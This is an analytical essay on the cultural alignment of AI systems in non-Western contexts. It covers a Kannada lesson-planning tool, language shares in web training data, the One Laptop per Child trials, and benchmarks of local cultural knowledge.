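# Cultural alignment of AI in non-Western contexts and the case for sustained work with local communities

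## What is claimed and what would count as evidence

Cultural alignment is the fit between what an AI system produces and the language, knowledge, values and institutions of the people who use it. It matters because developers train most large AI models mainly on English and Western text, while teachers, health workers, farmers and courts in Africa, Asia and Latin America now rely on services that run on those models. The usual label for these settings, "non-Western contexts", groups together very different places because it covers everywhere outside Europe, North America and the settler majorities of Australasia. "Global South", meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, is only a little more precise.

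Many people who build such services think that fitting them to local life takes continuing work with local educators, experts and communities, and that adapting a model once, before launch, is not enough. This is an empirical claim, so it should be possible to say in advance what evidence would support or contradict it.

### Four layers of fit

Shiksha Copilot is a lesson-planning tool that about 1,100 teachers in India use. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed one of its developers. The developer said that for a lesson on the vitamins and minerals in everyday food, the model often suggested dishes like Caesar salad, which children in rural India do not come across. The developer thought this might hurt learning, but no measurement supported that guess. The interview also dates from mid-2025,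 and newer models have since replaced the ones it describes. The example is still useful because such a lesson can fail to fit its students in several different ways.

One is language. Many of the lessons have to be in Kannada, the main language of the state of Karnataka. Kannada is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech for training, however many people speak it. The team found that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote good lessons in English but performed poorly in Kannada, so the team generated the lessons in English and translated them with Sarvam 2B, an Indian model. This method can produce lessons in flawless Kannada that still use culturally unfamiliar examples, such as Caesar salad.

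The salad example shows a gap in factual knowledge about which dishes these children eat, what their families call them, and what nutrients the dishes contain. Much of this is local knowledge, which people use every day and may never have written down. It also varies within India. Experts on the project divided Karnataka alone into northern, southern and coastal regions because cuisine, climate and dialect differ among them.

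Values raise a separate problem. A lesson that listed beef as a source of iron would be accurate, but it would be a serious mistake in many Indian classrooms, where diet is tied to religion and caste. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the tool, reports that content filters and built-in prompts keep out caste-related material. Such filters can block offensive text, but they cannot identify which foods a mixed class can discuss comfortably.

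Finally, government guidelines prescribe a format for lesson plans, which teachers submit to their supervisors as official records. According to an education expert on the project, teachers would not consider a plan in any other format, however good its content. Karnataka and neighboring Telangana prescribe different formats.

Language model researchers have given this institutional layer little attention. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) sorts 127 publications by the element of culture they address, from dialects to morals, but has no separate category for institutional rules. A model could therefore do well on the published tests and still draft a plan that no teacher can hand in. The institutional layer can also change faster than others. A ministry can change a curriculum or a form from one school year to the next, while regional cooking shifts over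 decades.

### Why a model offers the salad

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training starts from random weights. The training software has the model assign probabilities to the next token in a passage from the training data, then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The software adjusts the weights to make that penalty slightly smaller, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text. Afterwards developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful and also makes its answers reflect the raters' tastes.

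In Aeon's *Holes in the web*, Dennison imagines training data in which 60 percent of the favourite foods are pizza, 30 percent pasta and 10 percent biriyani. In practice, a model tends to answer "pizza" more than 60 percent of the time, an effect he calls "mode amplification". He attributes this to next-token training, which is not quite right, because the penalty above is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. Much of the excess comes later. Services often sharpen the probabilities before they pick a token. At a common "temperature" setting of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, which raises pizza to 78 percent and cuts biriyani to 2. If the software always picks the most likely token, biriyani never appears. Training on human ratings can narrow the answers further.

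Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, tested the link between how often a culture appears in training data and what a model says about it. They used OLMo-7B because its training data is openly searchable. They had it complete a sentence about what a neighbour from a given culture probably likes to eat for dinner, 300 times for each of 110 cultures, then searched the training data for documents linking each dish to the culture. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more dishes the model had evidently learned for it (a rank correlation of 0.67). Generic foods such as chicken, rice and meat made up about 4 percent of the distinct items but 79 percent of the responses.

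OLMo-7B is small and old, so these percentages will not carry over to current models. But India was among the five cultures for which it had learned the most dishes. A model can evidently have learned many Indian dishes and still produce a Western default, like the salad, when nothing in the request points to India. That would explain why the Shiksha Copilot developers needed only to add an instruction that explicitly asked for Indian examples.

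Their remedy was an in-context adaptation, which changes the model's input but not its weights. Besides instructions, developers can supply sample answers, glossaries, or passages that software fetches from a chosen set of documents, such as the state's textbooks (a technique called retrieval). In-weight adaptation changes the weights by training the model further, for instance on several thousand Kannada lessons. In-context changes are quick to make and easy to reverse, but they depend on abilities the model already has, and no instruction will produce fluent text in a language that the training data barely contained. In-weight changes can add such an ability, but they need a lot of data, and a team that moves to a newer base model has to repeat the training. Liu and colleagues also warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets worse at general tasks as it gets better at the special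 one.

### Telling one-time adaptation from sustained collaboration

The choice between in-context and in-weight methods is independent of how long the work goes on. A team can write an instruction once and never look at it again, or retrain a model every year with local teachers' corrections. One-time adaptation means fitting a model to a place before launch, with no standing arrangement to revise it. Sustained collaboration means a standing arrangement in which local people help design, check, correct and update the system for as long as it is in use. To classify a real project, one could visit it a year after launch and ask:

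- Do particular local people, such as teachers, nurses or agronomists, have paid or protected time for this work?
- Do the mistakes that users notice reach those people?
- Can they get the instructions, the documents or the model changed?
- Will the arrangement last as long as the service does?

Work counts as sustained collaboration only if the answer to all four questions is yes. A series of workshops with a hundred teachers before launch is one-time adaptation, however thorough the workshops are. A service that a vendor's engineers update every month without consulting anyone local is also one-time adaptation as far as collaboration goes. Doctors who approve each answer before it goes out are doing human review, which becomes part of a sustained collaboration only if their corrections are fed back into the system. A single project can contain both kinds of work. Adding a line about Indian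 food to the instructions was a one-time fix, but teachers have to check Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans again whenever the curriculum changes.

### Three rival positions

Some people think better general models will close the gap on their own. Each generation of models has covered rarer facts and smaller languages, and local engineering can be obsolete within a year or two. Dennison and colleagues do not take this view, but they report a case that supports it. PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, trained its own Swahili model, which commercial models eventually outperformed. The obvious difficulty with this view is knowledge that nobody has written down or that changed last week.

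A more modest view is that one good adaptation is enough. The local facts that a lesson on nutrients needs to get right mostly change slowly, and a single instruction dealt with the salad. Standing arrangements also take money and teachers' time that a poor school system could spend elsewhere. If this view is right, much of the continuing work that builders describe is either avoidable or ordinary software maintenance.

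The third position is that the work has to continue. Dennison and colleagues conclude that developers and local experts should collaborate as equal partners throughout a system's life, because gaps in language and knowledge kept surfacing as people used the services. Liu and colleagues also recommend treating cultural adaptation as an ongoing process. Shrestha, Luvanda and Razzaq (2026), in *Feminist and Global South perspectives on AI-supported learning environments*, call for local co-design, community ownership and training for teachers. They argue partly on grounds of justice that people in the Global South should help govern the systems that teach their children. No trial could refute that argument, because it doesn't depend on whether collaboration improves test scores. The claim that collaboration makes services work better can be tested, and the positions predict different results.

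| Position | Tests of models | Running services | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better general models suffice | Unadapted models improve on local questions until they do as well there as on Western ones | Local corrections dwindle and teams remove their custom components | A new unadapted model serves users as well as an adapted one |
| One good adaptation suffices | Scores jump with adaptation and then hold | Errors drop at launch and stay low after the local team leaves | Adaptation helps, and continuing work adds nothing further |
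| The work has to continue | Scores rise on the material covered, much less on new or finer-grained questions | New errors keep appearing, and quality falls where local work stops | Continuing work beats one-time adaptation, by a margin that grows |

A well-run service with a standing local team is consistent with every row of this table, because nobody has observed the same service without the team. The most informative comparison would use the same base model throughout, give some districts a one-time adaptation and others a standing local team, and run through at least one change of curriculum. Even if the districts with standing teams did better, that might only show that lessons need maintenance, since a vendor's engineers might be able to keep them up to date without local collaboration. Each position may well be right about a different part of the service, with general progress in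 AI improving the Kannada grammar while somebody in Karnataka still has to keep track of the lesson format.

### One Laptop per Child and the amplification argument

The case for sustained work draws on earlier technology projects that disappointed, and One Laptop per Child is the standard example. As Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues recount in *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced the programme in 2005, promising a $100 laptop for children in poor regions. Governments ended up paying about $200 per laptop, and Peru, the largest customer, bought 902,000.

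Dennison and colleagues attribute the disappointment to untrained teachers, unadapted curricula and a lack of electricity and internet access, citing Morgan Ames's book *The Charisma Machine*. Ames did fieldwork in Paraguay. According to a review in Communications of the ACM, she found that most children who owned the laptops did not use them, because the machines broke or the children found them boring, and that the classrooms she visited had a single power plug. The Paraguay project is one small programme, however, and there is stronger evidence from Peru.

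Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, followed 531 rural Peruvian primary schools for ten years after a random draw decided which would get laptops. They found no significant effect on academic performance, on completing primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment, and some evidence that fewer pupils advanced to the next grade. Pupils became better at using the laptops but showed no gain in cognitive skills. Control schools later received some machines, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, but the difference in access remained large.

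Neglect of teachers and lack of electricity do not fully explain Peru's results. Most teachers in the laptop schools took a 40-hour course on operating the machines and teaching with them, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), and the government supplied solar panels where schools lacked power. Even so, the teachers' digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in class. The short course resembles one-time adaptation, so the result is consistent with the third position. But the trial had no group of schools with continuing support, so it cannot show that such support would have helped. Uruguay gives some reason to doubt that it would have, because the country built a lasting national programme around its laptops, yet a study that Cueto and colleagues cite found no effect there on high school graduation or entry to higher education.

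*LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for an AI language tutor, objects to the precedent on different grounds, attributing the Peruvian result to the software. It argues that nothing on those machines could hold a conversation, listen to a learner or correct a sentence, so the failure tells us little about AI that can. Cueto and colleagues lend this some support, noting that studies of specific learning platforms have had more positive results than studies of laptops alone, especially when pupils used the platforms after school. Those pupils also got extra hours of instruction, which may account for part of the gain.

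The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama concluded from projects of this kind that technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity" (quoted in LIRNEasia's *Can telecenters and OLPC end poverty*, 2010). In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he attributes the effect to differences in access, capacity and motivation. With a lesson planner, differences in access would favour schools with reliable power and connections. Differences in capacity would favour the experienced teacher, who spots the Caesar salad and swaps in a local dish, over the struggling one, who reads it out. Motivation would affect how teachers use the planner, and a teacher who mainly wants paperwork for the supervisor would use it to produce that.

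*Need Patience*, a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, credits rapid technological progress with helping to cut absolute poverty in developing countries from 29 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2004. Those figures describe whole economies, while Toyama mainly criticized projects that delivered equipment to places with little capacity to use it, so both could be right.

Toyama's amplification argument gives the third position only qualified support. If he is right, a standing committee of teachers will achieve little in a school system where teachers have no time to spare, because the committee also depends on existing capacity. A language model may be a partial exception, since it can explain a concept that the teacher has not mastered and so supply some of the missing capacity. Trials can test this by measuring who gains most from AI, which should be the stronger teachers and pupils if it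 mostly magnifies capacity, and the weaker ones if it supplies capacity.

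## Audits of training data

Researchers audit training data to find out what a model could have learned from it. They take all or part of a text collection, choose a unit to count (pages, websites or words), and run software that guesses the language of each item. Then they compare the total for each language with a baseline, usually its number of speakers. Some audits also trace who published the text, or which people and places it describes.

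The leading AI companies do not publish their full training data, so most audits examine a public substitute, usually Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers draw on. A program called CLD2 identifies up to three languages for each page, and Common Crawl counts the first of them in its statistics. Developers then filter the archive, give some languages extra weight and add other material. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) notes, for instance, that Microsoft's Phi-4 model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which AI systems had generated around 40 percent. Counts of web pages do not capture such additions, so a model's training data may differ a good deal from what Common Crawl's figures describe.

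### Shares of pages and shares of people

Dennison writes in an essay for Aeon that English makes up 44 percent of Common Crawl, Hindi 0.2 percent and Tamil 0.04 percent. These shares have changed only slightly since. In the March 2026 crawl, English accounted for 41.06 percent of pages and Tamil for 0.049 percent, according to the Common Crawl statistics used in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) to choose languages for a test of models. The 30 languages in *M-GATE* do not include Hindi. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of Indian-language web pages, also reports Hindi's share as 0.2 percent, but does not specify which crawl.

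About 7.5 percent of the world's people speak Hindi, but only 0.2 percent of the archive's pages are in Hindi. Dividing the share of pages by the share of speakers gives 0.027, or about one thirty-seventh of a proportional share. The ratio for English is 2.3, so the archive holds roughly 85 times as many pages per English speaker as per Hindi speaker. The table gives the ratios for other languages, using the speaker numbers in *M-GATE* and a world population of 8.3 billion.

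| Language | Share of the world's people | Share of pages | Pages relative to a proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.009% | 0.049% | 5 times |
| Polish | 0.5% | 2.04% | 4 times |
| English | 18% | 41.06% | 2.3 times |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 0.65% | one seventh |
| Tamil | 1.0% | 0.049% | one twenty-first |
| Hindi | 7.5% | 0.2% | one thirty-seventh |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.16% | 0.003% | about one fiftieth |
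| Tagalog | 1.0% | 0.010% | about one hundredth |

Basque and Tamil have the same share of pages, although Tamil has over a hundred times as many speakers. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine web is mostly in English, which partly explains why Tagalog does worst in the table. The ratio therefore depends on both how many speakers are online and which language they choose to write in.

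Measurement error also explains some of the gap. CLD2 can identify only 160 languages, and Burkert and colleagues think the statistics undercount languages in non-Latin scripts. Vaughan's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), published for Common Crawl, lists a smaller share for Panjabi, which has more than 100 million speakers, than for Welsh, which has fewer than a million. Common Crawl has been asking volunteers to suggest websites in neglected languages. When Vaughan wrote, 42 files of suggestions were waiting for a native speaker to check them, including seven in languages that CLD2 cannot recognize. Common Crawl also worked with language communities on its *CommonLID* (2026), which tests how well language detectors work on web text in 109 languages.

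Other counts of the web differ from Common Crawl's and from each other. *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, by the survey firm W3Techs, counts websites and put English at 49.6 percent in February 2026 and Hindi at less than 0.1 percent. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, accounts for sites that exist in several languages and relies partly on estimates. It puts English at about 20 percent of pages and Hindi at 3.77 percent, which would be half of a proportional share. Common Crawl's figure is more relevant to training a model because it measures the text that a crawler actually collected. But if OBDILCI's figure for Hindi is even roughly right, the web has a lot of Hindi text that developers could still collect.

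### How much text there is

Comparing the amount of text in a language with its number of speakers measures fairness, but how well a model handles the language depends more on how much of that text the model has seen. According to Common Crawl's totals, one crawl from March 2025 held about 2.7 billion pages. At that size, Hindi's 0.2 percent share is more than five million pages, Tamil's is about 1.3 million, Kinyarwanda's is 80,000, and that of Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, is fewer than 3,000. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality rises with the logarithm of a language's share (a correlation of 0.86), so each tenfold increase in share goes with a similar gain in quality. They also found that newer models have been narrowing the gap between languages.

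Joshi and colleagues published the best-known classification of languages by available data in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). They sorted languages into six classes by how much raw text and how many labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for a task) each had. Class 0, "The Left-Behinds", had virtually no raw text, and Joshi and colleagues thought that bringing these languages into the digital world would take an enormous and probably impossible effort. Dennison cites their finding that 88 percent of languages were in this class. Class 1 had some raw text, class 2 also had a small set of labelled data, and class 5 held languages like English that benefit from every advance.

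Researchers still use the scheme. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech data, puts Hindi in class 4, Bengali in 3, Swahili and Yoruba in 2, and Assamese in 1. Hindi is therefore one step from the top, although Dennison, thinking of its speakers, calls it low-resource. The classification is based on a language's datasets, which are a better guide than its speakers to what a model can do.

Later counts have found some text in many more languages, but rarely much of it. *DCAD-2000* (2025) assembled web text in 2,282 languages and rated only 155 as having a high or medium amount. In December 2025, Wilson and colleagues collected descriptions of 554,300 ready-made datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share data and models. English-only datasets made up 57 percent of the volume, more than English's share of web pages. The descriptions included 7,934 languages, but 96 percent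 of those appeared only in multilingual collections. These totals are rough because uploaders write the language tags themselves and only about a tenth of the datasets had any.

*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorted 6,420 languages by number of speakers and by vitality, meaning roughly whether people still pass the language on to their children. Many were stable but had a small or moderate number of speakers. People use these languages every day, but there may never be enough web text in most of them to train a model.

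### What the text contains

Counting pages by language does not show who wrote them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the English text in most crawls of FineWeb, a cleaned dataset built from Common Crawl. Government-controlled outlets, as opposed to independent public broadcasters, accounted for less than 40 percent of the state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in a crawl from mid-2025. In a language where ordinary people write little online, a government that publishes steadily could supply a much larger share of a model's training text about politics. Religious organizations could have a similar influence. *OpenBibleTTS* takes its speech for 37 languages, 19 of them African, from the Bible, so it does not cover subjects such as maize prices or ration cards.

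Cleaning can distort the text further. Developers discard junk with simple rules, such as a minimum number of words, but *DCAD-2000* shows that typical word counts differ so much between languages that fixed thresholds work badly. Distortion from translation is harder to detect. If someone runs an American recipe site through a translation program and posts the result in Tamil, an audit will count the pages as Tamil.

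Some audits examine whom and what a dataset describes. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined entries for people in Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia. English is listed as a language for 29.8 percent of these people and Hindi for 0.17 percent. Every entry had a name label in English, but only 5.1 percent had one in Swahili. The imbalance partly reflects who enters the data. Czech, which has about 10 million speakers, is listed for 7.4 percent of people, probably more because Czech cataloguers are diligent than because so many Czechs are notable. A developer who used Wikidata to teach a model facts would pass on the imbalance whatever its cause.

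Audits of where text comes from are cruder. They can use web addresses, since those ending in .in or .ke point to India or Kenya. But about 55 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl were at generic addresses such as .com, which Common Crawl cannot assign to a continent, so a Kenyan newspaper with a .com address is left out of the count by continent.

### Knowledge that never became text

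Most of the world's nearly 7,400 languages have no written record, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. Even where a written form exists, many people use one language at home and another for school, office work and the internet, so the home language leaves little text. Voice notes and phone calls leave no text unless somebody transcribes them, which is slow, and harder in a language without a settled spelling. *VAANI* (2026), a project that records speech across India's districts, has 14,868 hours of Hindi, of which it has transcribed 957, or about 6 percent. It has transcribed 7 percent of its English recordings, so the bottleneck is the cost of transcription rather than neglect of Hindi. Models can now train directly on audio, which may make that bottleneck less important, but only for speech that somebody has recorded.

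Dennison cites a study of medicinal plants to show how much knowledge may be tied to small languages. Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte published the study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2021. They gathered documented uses of 3,597 plant species by speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries* explains that they grouped the ailments into 20 broad categories, such as digestive problems and poisoning. They counted each use of a plant for a category as one medicinal use, which gave 12,495 uses. More than 75 percent of these were unique, meaning that the records attributed each one to speakers of a single language.

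The figure could be too low or too high. Broad categories lower it, because two peoples who use the same plant for quite different stomach complaints count as sharing one use. Patchy fieldwork raises it, because a fever remedy that a botanist records in one village looks unique if nobody asks the neighbours. The fieldwork has certainly been patchy. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026), a larger follow-up on the Amazon basin, compiled 90,536 reports of plant use from 700 publications. It linked 74 percent of the plants' uses to a single culture, but five cultures supplied 47 percent of all the reports, and half of Amazonia's Indigenous groups did not appear in the literature.

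Researchers who compared neighbouring groups directly have sometimes found much more overlap. *Standard medical ethnobotany of Kohistan, North Pakistan* reports that all the language groups in its area used at least 63 percent of the medicinal plant species. Overlap is more likely here because the figure is based on plants rather than particular uses, and because the groups live side by side. Still, it suggests that the 75 percent figure should not be applied to other regions.

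Keeping a language in use does not always preserve its speakers' knowledge. In Bolivia, *Traditional knowledge hiding in plain sight* found that people who knew more plant names in the Chácobo language also knew more species and uses, although the interview method partly guaranteed this result. But in the Italian Alps, *When minority language persistence is not enough* (2026) found that the minority languages were still in use, with support from schools, while everyday use of wild plants had shrunk since the 1980s. In the Mòcheno-speaking community, the number of plants used had fallen by 65 percent. A large new collection of Mòcheno text would preserve the language but might contain little of what earlier speakers knew about plants.

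Cámara-Leret's two studies are also weak evidence about undigitized knowledge because they count only uses that had already appeared in print. An audit cannot count unrecorded knowledge, but fieldwork can turn up some of it. The Kohistan researchers, for example, recorded medicinal uses that were new to the literature. Other evidence comes from individual cases, several of which Dennison collected in India. For centuries, a community called the Neerugantis managed the linked lakes that supplied Bengaluru with water. They controlled the flow and advised farmers on which crops to plant, depending on the rains. Centralized water systems later displaced them, but people restoring the lakes now consult Neeruganti elders, whose knowledge is unwritten. In another case, an architect told Dennison that he had missed the chance to learn how to make a type of limestone brick because the last artisan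 who knew the method had died.

Better general models cannot supply knowledge that appears in no training data, such as the methods of a craft known to a few elders. But collecting it may not require indefinite work. A team could interview the remaining elders once, and the record would not go out of date quickly because so few people still practise the craft. The case for continuing work is stronger for knowledge that keeps changing, such as which pests have arrived this season.

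Documented knowledge may still go unused. SEVA, an Indian non-profit, has documented more than 8,600 local farming practices since 1992. Its founder told Dennison that funders question their scientific standing, while universities see little reason to test them and have suggested that SEVA pay for the tests. A manager of a chatbot that serves more than eight million farmers in Asia and Africa told him that the chatbot leaves out many local practices that might work, because the research literature does not cover them and recognized sources are easier to defend if something goes wrong. That caution is reasonable when a bad answer could ruin a farmer's harvest. Dennison remains unsure whether the herbal remedy his father took for a tumour had any effect. An audit can show that a dataset leaves out a practice, but the practice must still be tested to find out whether it works.

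### Whether more data would fix the imbalance

Dennison argues that adding more diverse data would not be enough. He says that models over-produce whatever is already common, and that people increasingly read one AI summary instead of comparing several pages. AI-written text then fills the web and becomes training data for the next models, so rare knowledge gets rarer with each round. He calls this "knowledge collapse", a term he borrows from the researcher Andrew Peterson.

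Dennison supports the amplification step only with his invented pizza example, in which biriyani has 10 percent of the data and, at a temperature of 0.5, about 2 percent of the answers. Suppose a developer adds enough text to raise biriyani's share of the data to 20 percent, leaving pizza with 53 percent and pasta with 27. Squaring and rescaling these shares gives biriyani 10 percent of the answers. That is only half its share of the data, so Dennison is right that the imbalance persists, but doubling biriyani's share of the data has raised its share of the answers almost fivefold. Amplification makes new data more effective as a food gets closer to the leader, and it would favour biriyani if biriyani took the lead.

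The example also depends on a question that mentions no place. When a user asks about favourite foods in Hyderabad, the relevant proportions are those in text about Hyderabad, where biriyani may well come first. Extra text about a place should therefore help a lot when a question names the place, but rather less otherwise. A service can close much of the remaining gap by instructing the model, as Shiksha Copilot's developers did when they asked for Indian examples.

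There is less evidence for the feedback loop. If AI were making the dominant language more dominant, English's share of websites should be rising, but in W3Techs' count it fell from 63.6 percent in January 2022 to 49.6 percent in February 2026. The loop could still exist, because some of the new pages may be machine translations of English ones. The web would then be adding languages without adding more diverse knowledge, which is close to what Dennison fears.

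The main objection to all these audits is that models transfer knowledge between languages. A multilingual model uses the same weights for every language, and training tends to give sentences with the same meaning similar internal representations. A model that has learned how vaccines work from English text can therefore explain it in Tamil, even if few Tamil pages do. To that extent, a language's share of the training text is a poor measure of what a model can explain in that language, and the figure of one thirty-seventh for Hindi overstates the disadvantage of asking about vaccines or algebra in Hindi.

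Transfer works less well for what is specific to a language or place. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences that test grammar rules English lacks, and asked models whether each sentence was correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36. The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five weaker models misjudged, so the score exaggerates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Still, it shows that a model can write a language fluently without mastering its rules. Transfer is even more limited for local facts, because a model can only transfer what somebody has written or recorded in at least one language.

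## Tests of local knowledge

Audits of training data estimate what a model could have learned about a place. Researchers can test what it knows more directly by asking it questions and comparing its answers with those of people who live there. The tests described here, called benchmarks, cover facts and customs. Research on values, which have no correct answers, relies on opinion surveys instead.

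### How a local question is made

BLEnD tests knowledge of everyday matters such as food, school, family and holidays. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended it to 33 combinations of language and place and ran a competition on it. One question is "What is the most common snack for school children in the U.S.?" The team adapted it for Australia by changing only the country. A lesson planner like Shiksha Copilot needs this kind of knowledge to choose a suitable example.

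Local people supply the correct answers because no reference book contains them. For each place, at least five native speakers answered from their own experience, without using AI or a search engine. The organizers merged different spellings of the same answer but kept "fruit" and "mango" separate because "mango" is more specific. In the short-answer version, a model writes its own answer. After software removes differences such as accents or word endings, that answer must be identical to one given by a local person. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks from four options from different countries, and the correct option is the one that got the most votes from local people.

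Scores depend heavily on the question format. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered in English about Morocco, it got 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions right but only 43 percent of the short-answer ones. Guessing alone would score 25 percent on multiple choice, and a model can often do better by ruling out answers that belong to other countries. A teacher who asks for a lesson plan gives the model no answers to choose from, so the short-answer scores are a better guide to how a service would perform. They are probably somewhat too low, because exact matching rejects some good answers. One team's score in Persian rose by 18 percentage points when people re-marked its answers.

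### Why a translated exam measures something else

Most tests in languages other than English are translations. The usual source is MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, written in English and partly about American law and history. Translating these questions into Yoruba doesn't change their subject matter, so the translated test measures whether a model can recall in Yoruba what it probably learned from English text.

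By that measure, models have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score on translated MMLU as a percentage of its score in English. On an earlier version of the page, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, reached 80.3 percent in Yoruba and 89.8 percent in Swahili. The best model on the current page reaches 98.5 percent in Yoruba and 99.2 percent in Swahili. The weakest model there reaches only 87 percent in Yoruba, which matters because services with small budgets often run cheaper models.

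Some questions cannot be translated into every language. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense. For one part of it, they translated 103 English questions into 131 language varieties, avoiding local references as far as possible. They dropped two questions about compass directions from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, because it has no words for north, south, east or west. They dropped another question from every version because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for melting and dissolving.

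The other part of *Global PIQA* has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties. Native speakers wrote these directly in their own language, and about 60 percent of them concern local foods, customs or other culturally specific matters. Comparing the two parts helps to separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of a place. In Lingala, a language of the two Congos, the best model got 92 percent of the translated questions right and 72 percent of the local ones. The difference in knowledge is larger than the difference in scores, because the translated questions have four options and the local ones only two. If the model either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew about 89 percent of the translated answers and 44 percent of the local ones. Part of the drop may be due to harder questions, since each group of writers set its own.

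Questions written in the local language may not be about local matters. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares translated and original tests in northern European languages, found that the original ones vary widely in how much they focus on local matters. A school exam in Estonian need not be about Estonia, while a test called SwedishFacts specifically covers Swedish people and events. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) addressed this by paying native speakers to mark whether each question required knowledge of the place, such as its laws, festivals or schools, or only general knowledge.

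### Questions that general knowledge cannot answer

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to write questions that a model could not answer from English text. Native speakers of 11 languages drew 1,064 questions from local sources such as encyclopedias, government sites and regional forums, and each question had one short, checkable answer. The team then searched for direct evidence in English and found it for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

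They gave the questions to 21 models. The main score combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, so both wrong answers and frequent refusals lower it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68.7 out of 100, compared with 55.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 26.2 for MiniMax-M2.5, which came last. Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked all the answers, which may have helped it, although it only had to check each one against a fixed answer.

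Most of the models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time even when their stated confidence was above 90 percent. Web search added only 4 or 5 points for two models and nothing for a third, partly because search engines index local sources badly. In nearly half of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified a practice, belief or symbol, a mistake that a teacher from elsewhere could easily miss.

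OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of knowledge about India. For the test, 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Kannada, on subjects from food to law. They also listed what a good answer to each question should contain or avoid, and weighted each point. A model then marks answers against the list. When OpenAI released the test in November 2025, its GPT-5 model scored below 40 percent, according to the website Parameter. OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, which partly explains the low score.

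Scores are much higher on MILU, another test of Indian languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 93.0 percent across ten Indian languages and English. Both tests are meant to measure knowledge of Indian culture. Models improved in the ten months between the two results, but the way each team chose and marked its questions probably explains more of the difference. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 94.0 percent on Global MMLU, a version of the translated exam in 42 languages. On INCLUDE, which collects questions from regional exams in 44 languages, Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5 percent, according to a list of Anthropic's figures in a Hacker News discussion of the *System Card*.

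### Giving practical help

A model may have learned that incense is part of a wedding ritual and still fail to raise the question of whether the hotel allows it. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests practical help in conversations set in ten countries of East and Southeast Asia. One AI model plays a user with a particular background and gradually reveals the details of a problem. The model under test sees only the conversation. Afterwards, the model that played the user marks the result against a hidden list of what good advice should include and which taboos and dangers it should avoid.

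In one example, a Malaysian Chinese father is negotiating with a hotel about a morning tea ceremony for his child's wedding. Good advice would be to get a written clause on which rituals the hotel permits, and the assistant fails if it overlooks the conflict between those rituals and the hotel's safety rules. In the conversation that Tan and colleagues published, the simulated father had to point out that the assistant missed fire safety for the incense. The judge still gave the assistant 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, which seems generous.

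Tan and colleagues ran 14,610 conversations with each of 18 models and averaged each model's marks for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 4.28 out of 5, and Mistral Small scored lowest, at 3.25. Mistral Small avoided every listed taboo and danger in 68 percent of its conversations, the lowest share, and GPT-5.4 did so in 91 percent, the highest. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

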